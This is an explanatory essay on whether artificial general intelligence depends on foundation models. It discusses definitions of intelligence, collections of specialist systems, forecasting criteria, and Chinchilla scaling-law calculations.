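# Does artificial general intelligence depend on foundation models, or could domain-specific systems reach general capability?

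## What does it mean to say that AGI depends on foundation models?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, although definitions differ on how many tasks and how close a match. Most leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pursue it by training one large model, called a foundation model, on data from many fields and then adapting it to particular tasks. An older approach builds a separate system for each problem, such as one program to play Go and another to predict the shapes of proteins. People disagree about whether such specialised systems could be combined into general intelligence or whether AGI requires a foundation model. The answer affects forecasts, because forecasters who think AGI requires foundation models will date it by the progress of those models, while those who doubt this will also follow other lines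 of research.

### How a model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, the parameters have random values and the output is noise. Training repeatedly gives the network an example, uses a formula to measure the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion.

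A language model handles text as tokens, pieces that mostly lie between single characters and whole words: a common word is usually one token, a rare word several. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The model computes the probability of a passage x, which consists of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each given all those before it:

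p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the parameters so that real text becomes more probable under this formula. The correct answer at each step is the next token in the passage, so nobody has to label the data by hand. This is called self-supervision, and it lets developers train on far more text than annotators could label.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, before anyone adapts the model to a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Reinforcement learning uses scores, called rewards, instead of the correct answers used in the other methods. The model tries something and receives a reward, and the algorithm makes well-rewarded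 behaviour more likely. Laboratories apply it after pre-training, for instance to make models follow instructions. An agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps.

### Foundation models and domain-specific systems

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, and can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. Its examples were GPT-3, Google's language model BERT, and CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. The definition requires broad data and adaptability, but it does not require a model to use language. A follow-up two months later, *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021), called foundation models "a strict superset"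 of large language models and listed other kinds for images, code, proteins, speech and molecules.

Foundation models need not be limited to text, which matters for one common objection to the AGI programme, that a machine that has only read text has no contact with the physical world. Bommasani and Liang accepted that such contact is important and replied that foundation models can have it. Besides CLIP, they cited MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT, which joins a language model to a separate neural model of how objects behave. These were small research systems, far from a working robot, but they show that the objection applies to text-only models and not to foundation models in general. The Stanford group also chose the word "foundation" to describe something unfinished that others must build on, and described such a model as only one component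 of an AI system. The term in its original sense therefore does not imply that a foundation model alone would amount to general intelligence.

The definition sets no threshold for breadth. A model trained on millions of protein sequences can serve many tasks in biology and none in law. If every such model counts, nearly any large modern network will qualify, and the claim that AGI needs a foundation model will mean almost nothing. The AGI debate is about breadth across fields, so for this purpose a protein model is domain-specific, even if biologists have good reason to call it a foundation model.

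The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, "general-purpose AI", for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This definition describes what a system does and sets no condition on how it is built, so a well-integrated set of specialist systems could qualify without containing a foundation model.

A domain-specific system is one that its developers design, train and evaluate for one field or task. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a clear case because it has no use outside Go. Its neural networks identified promising moves and evaluated positions, while a search procedure explored possible continuations. Bommasani and colleagues cite it as evidence that neural networks can guide a search when there are far too many possibilities to check one by one.

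A specialised system can learn entirely from data, though people often confuse narrow scope with hand-built knowledge. Until about 2010, systems for recognising objects in photographs relied on rules that experts wrote to turn pixels into more useful features; SIFT, a method from 1999, is the standard example. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned its features from the pixels and did much better on ImageNet, a large test of image classification, but it was still a system for classifying images. The failure of hand-written features is therefore a poor argument against specialisation.

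Being small is also different from being narrow. Brown and colleagues trained a series of smaller but still general models alongside GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and tested them on the same range of language tasks. Conversely, a developer could train a model with billions of parameters for a single field. A narrow system can also be highly capable. Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman at the one thing it does, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

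### How the question arose

Until about 2019, machine learning's best-known successes were systems built for a single task. Radford and colleagues described the systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". They suspected that training on a single task, with data from a single domain, was a major reason these systems handled unfamiliar inputs badly.

A system for one task learns p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system has to do different things with the same input, so it must learn p(output | input, task). Earlier researchers had often built the task into the structure of the network. Radford and colleagues proposed a simpler way, which is to make the task part of the text. For example, an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence and its French version can form one sequence of tokens. Web pages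 contain many such sequences by accident, such as when a writer quotes a French phrase and explains it in English. Radford and colleagues conjectured that a large enough model, trained only to predict the next token of sufficiently varied text, would learn to perform the tasks that appear in it.

They tested this with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about 8 million web documents. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer (100 is a perfect match). It equalled or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the test's more than 127,000 training examples. On a harder test of factual questions, it answered only 4% correctly. These results gave the conjecture some support, but the method was far from practical use.

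GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen datasets without changing its parameters between tasks. Each prompt contained an instruction and either no worked examples, one, or as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several. On TriviaQA, a quiz test, adding examples raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%, a new best even when compared with fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. It did poorly on other tasks, including some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another, and models fine-tuned for a specific task still held most records. But one model did a passable job on many tasks for which nobody had separately trained it.

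Practice had begun to change earlier, and Bommasani and colleagues place the turning point at the arrival of BERT at the end of 2018. Self-supervised language modelling had been one specialty within language research. After 2019 the rest of the field built on it, and by 2021 almost all the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of pre-trained models. Researchers also found scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. These encouraged the view that larger models of the same kind might reach AGI.

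### Four claims

"AGI depends on foundation models" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Nobody can reach AGI without a foundation model. | One AGI whose makers used no foundation model at any stage |
| Component | AGI may be a collection of systems, but at least one part must be a foundation model or derive from one. | One AGI with no foundation model among its parts, and no part that developers fine-tuned or distilled from one |
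| Sufficiency | Scaling foundation models with present methods is enough to reach AGI. | Models that go on failing at something AGI requires, however far developers scale them, until a new method supplies it |
| First-arrival | Whatever is possible in principle, developers will in fact build the first AGI on a foundation model. | A first AGI that rests on something else |

(Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A specialist that learned in this way owes its ability to a foundation model even if it contains none.)

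Foundation models could be sufficient for AGI without being necessary, and the reverse is also possible. If one laboratory reached AGI by scaling present models, and another later reached it with a design that did not draw on them, foundation models would be sufficient but not necessary. If every workable design needed both a foundation model and a form of memory that nobody has yet invented, foundation models would be necessary but not sufficient.

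The position of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is close to the second case. According to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he considers further scaling of today's models the minimum AGI requires, and guesses that one or two more breakthroughs will also be needed, each on the scale of AlphaGo or of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. The Hans India's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI* quotes him as saying at the same event that the scaled systems will be "a key component of the final AGI system" and could be the whole of it. He is therefore firm that scaled models will be part of AGI, and he doubts, but does not rule out, that they will be enough on their own.

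The component claim is closer to the necessity claim than its milder wording suggests. It allows AGI to consist of many systems, but if every AGI must contain a foundation model or a descendant of one, then nobody can reach AGI without a foundation model. The necessity claim could be true without the component claim, because engineers might need a foundation model to write the code for their specialist systems even if no part of the finished machine descends from it.

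The first-arrival claim is a prediction about which kind of system will reach AGI first. It follows from the component claim, provided that AGI arrives at all. But it could also come true merely because most of the money and talent went into foundation models, even if AGI could be built without them, just as the first aeroplanes had propellers although flight doesn't require them.

Necessity and sufficiency also require different evidence. A single AGI built without a foundation model would disprove necessity, but no number of successes by foundation models can prove it, because an untried alternative might also work. Sufficiency would be proved by one success, though failures rarely settle the matter because a defender can say that a larger model is needed. The meaning of "present methods" also varies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5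 with less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and got better results by doing more work after pre-training. People who equate scaling with ever larger pre-training runs would count this as evidence against sufficiency, while those who include reinforcement learning among present methods would see it as a continuation of the same programme.

OpenAI's recent statements show why these claims need to be kept separate. Musser reports that the company described AGI as possibly here, or imminent, with the release of its model Astra on 3 September 2026. If that is right, first-arrival is true and sufficiency very probably is too, but necessity is no better supported than before. Musser also cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a much wider range of abilities. That would make language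 one route to general ability without showing that it is the only one. Musser notes that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher who denies that today's machines are general, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human and would have read far less. Nobody has built such a machine, but if somebody did, it would be evidence against necessity, whether or not Astra is AGI.

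Most public disputes mix these claims. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports on a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% thought AGI unlikely to come from scaling up current AI approaches. The headline is about language models, but the survey question covered all current approaches. It also concerned only whether scaling them up would be enough, so a respondent who believed that AGI needs a foundation model plus one new idea would have given the same answer as one who saw no future in foundation models. The survey dates from the months up to spring 2025, several generations of models ago.

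Grogan's paper has a similar ambiguity. It is a single-author opinion piece, mostly about the economics of the industry. Grogan rejects the idea that general intelligence will emerge from one large model trained end to end, and instead expects it to come from foundation models combined with retrieval systems, tools and software that coordinates them. This is an argument against sufficiency, at least where scaling means pre-training, but it is compatible with the component claim because foundation models are still among the parts.

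## Would a collection of specialised systems count as general intelligence?

The main alternative to one broad model is a collection of domain-specific systems that together handle tasks none could handle alone. If such a collection reached AGI without a foundation model behind it, it would refute the claim that AGI depends on foundation models. But people might not agree that it was AGI, because some definitions concern what a system can already do and others what it can learn to do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the best-known definitions by this distinction and by scope, which ranges from anything computable down to the useful part of what humans do.

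### An example

A hypothetical collection contains a hundred specialised systems, including one that reads chest scans and one that interprets contracts. An orchestrator splits each request, sends the pieces to these systems and joins the results. The developers have finished their work, and no part changes any more.

Suppose a hospital brings a dispute to a collection of specialised systems. The hospital's scanning software missed a tumour, and the contract requires the supplier to pay for any error that a competent radiologist would have avoided. The collection includes one system for reading scans and another for interpreting contracts, but none built for disputes of this kind. The scan system normally gives the probability that a tumour is present, but applying the contract requires an estimate of whether a competent radiologist would have noticed it. The collection can succeed if the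 orchestrator identifies this question and the scan system can answer it, so some of the work falls outside both specialist systems.

A weaving mill then asks the collection to operate a new computer-controlled loom, given the manual and an hour of practice. Many adults could learn the job, but none of the hundred specialists covers looms. The orchestrator can reject the job or pass it to the nearest specialist and probably get a useless answer.

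### What a system can do

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and so on. The agent, π, is any rule that turns the history so far into a next action. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, with a maximum of 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

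Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment with bounded reward. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 30-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 40-bit description. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor: an agent that does not know what environment it is in should favour the simplest explanation of what it has seen.

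The formula does not specify how the agent produces its actions. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that the measure applies to humans, animals and machines. Legg and Hutter do not discuss orchestrators, but a collection with an orchestrator is one agent under their definition, because it takes in a history and returns an action. If the orchestrator always recognised the environment at once and chose the best specialist for it, the collection would do as well in each environment as the best member for that environment. Its total score would then be at least as high as any single member's.

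That total could still be tiny. Legg and Hutter discuss Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which does extremely well in one complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Perfect chess then adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, and perfect play in a thousand environments of that complexity adds at most about 2^(−990). Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after each observation. It takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

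By this measure, failing with the loom barely lowers our imaginary collection's score, because the loom takes many bits to describe. The score falls far more if the collection cannot discover that one of two buttons always gives a reward. The collection therefore needs some part that can learn to handle simple, unfamiliar environments. Goldfeder and colleagues class the measure as a definition of doing, but it also rewards learning, because the agent starts without knowing its environment and any reward it misses while finding out lowers its score.

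The weighting is also the measure's most disputed feature. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments below that level. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure the length of descriptions. Legg and Hutter note that no program can compute K exactly, so practical tests can only approximate the measure. A collection of excellent specialised systems scores badly partly because of how the formula weights the tasks. Weights based on usefulness to people would give a very different ranking.

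### What a system can learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) rejects skill as a measure of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data, without the system having to cope with anything new. His example is a program that stores past situations, each with a good action, and looks up the one nearest to the present situation. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, though it has almost no ability to generalise.

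Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, how much practice it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones. By this measure, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks not disclosed in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet's paper also introduced ARC, a set of puzzles intended to test this ability. The latest version is ARC-AGI-3.

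Chollet separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it generates. An algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program, the fixed result of that training. Our collection consists of a hundred skill programs and an orchestrator. Under Chollet's definition, most of its intelligence belongs to the engineers and training algorithms that produced it. He would give the collection some credit for handling the hospital dispute, provided that no developer had foreseen such a case, because he counts the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. The collection acquires no skill in the loom example.

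The result changes if the system includes whatever builds the specialists. Chollet notes that one could count the developers as part of it. A company that builds a new specialist whenever a customer brings a new task does acquire skills, though humans supply much of the intelligence. If a program did the developers' job, gathering data and training a specialist for each new request, the program and the collection together would be an intelligent system in Chollet's sense. Its score would depend on how much practice it needed. He cites OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. A program that needed as much practice for every new field would be a very poor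 learner, even if the resulting specialists were good.

Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Legg and Hutter raise the same difficulty when they ask whether a young child, who adapts quickly but cannot do much yet, is as intelligent as an adult. Employers usually pay for what people can do, so an economic definition of AGI will tend to favour the adult.

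### The definitions in use

OpenAI's charter, as Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not rule out a collection of specialised systems or mention learning. In effect, it favours paid environments where Legg and Hutter favour simple ones. But paid work keeps changing. When a mill buys a new loom, for example, it needs workers who can learn to use it. A fixed collection would therefore gradually fall behind, and might meet the definition when released but not a few years later.

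Two other definitions are closer to Chollet's. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Proficiency means skill, but versatility probably includes coping with unfamiliar work, and a system that could not learn to use the loom would be less versatile than most educated adults. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2024), who propose levels of AGI, combine breadth with performance at or above the human level. A large enough collection could do well on both, although "a wide range of tasks" does not specify whether developers may choose the range in advance.

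Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids such vague terms by listing tests. The rules of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* require a system to

- pass for human in a typed conversation
- score at least 90% on sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
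- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The site now lists this question as Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the rules of a harder companion question. Under those rules, the system must pass a two-hour conversation with hostile judges, assemble a complicated model car, answer questions from many academic fields and solve programming problems like those used in job interviews.

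Both sets of rules require "a single unified software system", integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, or to report its progress while it plays a game. It must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" like those on the list. A collection of specialists could therefore pass every test without resolving the forecasting question. The forecasts exclude some routes to AGI by definition, including the one described by the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in which general ability first appears in a network of narrower agents that divide up the work. Such forecasts are not evidence that AGI needs a single model, because the questions already assume one. For anyone who would count a collection as AGI, the forecast dates are, if anything, too late.

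A unified system may still be unable to learn. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the worry that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might satisfy the harder question. In the older question, only the Atari game directly measures learning. A single network trained for exactly the listed tests would be unified but still narrow. The harder question also now requires less breadth. Manifold's version requires at least 75% accuracy in every academic field and an average of 90%. The copy saved in March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average, so strong fields can make up for a weak one.

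A language model that calls tools is harder to classify. Many current systems send requests to a calculator, a search engine or some other program and use the results. If the model plans the work, interprets the results and can explain what it did, it looks like a single system applied to many problems and would probably pass. If it hands every exam question to an exam solver and every game to a game player, and only describes the results, it could still report its progress but would be very close to what the rules exclude. The rules don't distinguish between these cases, and leave contested ones to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

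Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this problem, because a tool inside the agent contributes to its score. Under Chollet's definition, intelligence depends on whether the model and its tools can acquire a new skill. A model that practised on the loom, wrote a control program and kept it for later use would be learning in his sense, but one that could only choose from a fixed list of tools would have the same weakness as our collection.

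### Are humans general?

All these definitions except Legg and Hutter's take humans as their standard, which Goldfeder and colleagues think is a mistake. The group includes Yann LeCun of New York University, who has long argued that human intelligence is specialised. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving about and recognising objects, and these tasks seem easy only because people do them so well. Chess seems hard because people are bad at it. Magnus Carlsen is excellent by human standards, but a program running on an ordinary computer can play far better. Chollet gives a similar example, though he regards humans as general within limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods.

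In a post on X in December 2025, Demis Hassabis objected that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argued that the human brain is general in another sense, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk endorsed this argument. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence, because their time, memory and attention are limited, and within those limits they can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems.

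Neither argument is quite convincing. Hassabis's standard is very easy to meet with unlimited time and memory. Legg and Hutter observe that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work without requiring much intelligence. The opposing argument, that people fail at most possible problems, matters little because most of those problems have no pattern and nobody needs to solve them. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet points out that this average weights all problems equally, whereas the problems that arise in our universe are a small and orderly selection. The two sides agree that people can learn a remarkable variety of useful things, and disagree mainly about whether to call this ability "general".

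Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the capacity to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect such systems to combine specialised modules, and they doubt that one AI will be the best at folding both proteins and laundry. However, a fixed set of specialists would not meet their definition, because it cannot adapt. The specialisation they favour results from learning, so it requires a way to produce new specialists quickly.

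A definition of general intelligence based on speed of learning also needs a set of tasks on which to measure that speed. Its proponents criticise OpenAI's definition because evaluators would need an ever-growing list of tasks to test it, but they don't specify which tasks are useful enough to include in their own set.

### The archipelago argument

Someone could accept that people are general and still object to a collection because a set of separate skills is not intelligence. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell take this position in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). In their view, an intelligent system compresses what it knows into a few broad ideas and applies them to new problems by analogy. Their main example is the inverse square law, a single formula that describes gravity, electric force and the fading of sound with distance. They call this doing "more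 with less", and contrast it with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" that gain abilities only by adding parts. A collection of specialists would be such an assemblage, even if it outperformed people in every field it covered.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, answers that most human thinking would also fail this test. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in 1980, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by dividing his army and attacking along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is similar, since several weak rays can be aimed at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 participants found it without a hint. Experts often do no better outside the situations they know. Neurologists perform poorly on heart cases, and chess masters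 lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are arranged at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge arbitrarily, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones.

Kilov concludes that human expertise is largely a store of patterns, each useful in a narrow area. If people count as intelligent on that basis, he argues, so should an "archipelago of experts", a system of perhaps millions of specialised modules with no shared representations or unifying principles. He grants that people sometimes transfer an idea from one field to another, as with the inverse square law, but thinks such cases are too rare to serve as the minimum standard for intelligence.

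His evidence is a good reason to reject compression and analogy as a requirement, but it does not show that a fixed archipelago would match a person. The studies he cites mostly concern skills that people already have. Those skills are narrow, but the same people had acquired them and could have acquired others. In one study, surgeons' years of practice did not predict their performance on a surgical simulator, but earlier experience with that simulator did, which suggests that practice on it helped them. In the tumour experiments, one sentence telling participants to use the story was enough to get them to apply knowledge they had failed to use. With this hint, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found at least a partial solution in another.

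Kilov's argument also gives less support to domain-specific systems than his metaphor suggests. He describes today's large language models as vast assemblages of specialised patterns, so an archipelago in his sense could exist inside one foundation model. If developers build it from separate systems, handling the hospital dispute would depend on the connections between the islands, which Kilov describes as tenuous. The loom requires a new island, which people can add to their skills with a manual and some practice. An artificial archipelago would need a part that learns new fields about as readily.

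## How does scaling one broad model produce competence in many fields?

Proponents of scaling argue that training one model to predict the next token of varied text can teach it skills in many fields, so nobody has to build a specialist system for each. Larger models trained on more data predict text better, and researchers can forecast the rate of improvement. Researchers disagree about whether the skills support one another inside the model or remain separate, as they would in a collection of specialist systems.

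### One training task, many skills

A language model's error, called its loss, is the average of −log p over all the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, and a confident mistake adds a lot.

Predicting different tokens requires different knowledge. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model needs grammar to favour "are" over "is", because the nearest noun is singular. After "The Peace of Westphalia was signed in", it needs the date. In a computer program, the next token may be the name of a variable defined forty lines earlier. After a passage about a bakery whose flour has doubled in price and whose customers refuse to pay more, the model has to follow the argument to predict that profits will fall. Each correct prediction lowers the same measure of error, so training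 rewards all these skills at once.

The choice of training text determines how much each field counts towards the loss. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) drew 55% of their training text from two collections of web pages, 30% from books, 10% from news, 4% from computer code and 1% from Wikipedia. The total loss is the average of the losses on these sources, weighted by their shares. Reducing the loss on code by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.004, while the same reduction on books lowers it by 0.03. Developers can therefore steer a model towards a field by adding text from it.

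A model has a limited number of parameters, so training favours solutions that work in several fields at once, such as one method of keeping track of who did what to whom. This sharing is not guaranteed, because a model could in principle also lower its loss by learning each field separately.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

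L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a sentence can often continue in several sensible ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

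To test their recommendations, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the formula gives

- size term: 406.4 / (70 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 0.08
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.16
- predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

Measured in natural logarithms, a loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14% (the geometric mean). At the floor of 1.69, that probability would be about 18%.

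DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was four times as large but had trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the two models needed about the same amount of computing. Gopher's size term is smaller, at 0.05, but its data term is 0.25, which makes its predicted loss 1.99. Chinchilla should therefore have the lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues report results for 19 parts of the Pile, a text collection that includes patents, court opinions, medical abstracts and mathematics problems, and Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all of them. It also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effects of model size and data.

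This result changed how laboratories divided computing power between model size and training text. An earlier scaling law, from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, a little over three.

The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times its data would take a hundred times the compute, and would cut the avoidable part of the loss from 0.25 to 0.12.

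The constants themselves turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They worked at the time for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Their version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication made the errors worse. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The new constants imply about 20, in line with two other methods in the original paper. They predict a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, so Chinchilla still ranks ahead, but the gap is half as large. A later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025),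 also confirmed the practical advice.

The formula does not require broad data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with models trained only on computer code, they found nearly the same best balance between model size and amount of data as for web text. A specialised model can therefore improve with scale in much the same way. The broad model gets its breadth from its data, and scaling makes it better at what those data contain.

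### What the law leaves open

The law predicts average loss, which may barely change when a model learns a new skill. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and mastering it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.0004, far less than the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes more generally that loss can be an imperfect guide to performance on language tasks.

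Test scores don't fill this gap, because they usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the test is too hard, then climb steeply and level off near the maximum. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0%, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. They note that forecasting is especially difficult before the steep part of the curve begins, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

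Performance does not always improve smoothly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses emergent abilities, which appear in large models but not in small ones, and inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task. It also covers grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to handle new examples long after memorising its training data. A forecaster can therefore be confident that a larger model will have a lower loss without knowing whether it can do a particular job.

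The scaling law does not specify a loss at which a model becomes generally intelligent, so it cannot show on its own that scaling is sufficient for AGI. To predict general intelligence from loss, a forecaster also needs evidence of how skills have changed as loss fell, and has to assume that the pattern will continue.

### The Bitter Lesson

Supporters of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His main reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computation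 becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes one of the hand-built systems, a medical program from the 1970s. The program's developers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules omitted any expertise that the doctors could not put into words. To avoid such dead ends, Sutton advises building in only "meta-methods", procedures by which a system can discover the complexity of the world for itself. Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, names search and learning as the main ones.

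"General" here describes the method, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. Sutton's examples include Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero is an even better example because it follows Sutton's advice almost perfectly. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and AlphaZero has no competence outside board games.

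The essay counts against collections of specialist systems in which engineers write the rules for dividing up the work, since those rules are built-in human knowledge. It is consistent with a collection whose orchestrator learned to divide the work and whose specialists learned from data, so it does not imply that AGI needs one model for all fields. Sutton's claim is also about the long run, so even if he is right, a system with a lot of built-in knowledge could be ahead for a few years.

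### Do models have a general ability?

If training on broad text produces one underlying ability, models that do well on one kind of test should do well on others. Psychologists found this pattern in people over a century ago. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to such correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has, so a person whose skills are all mediocre can fit the pattern as well as a genius.

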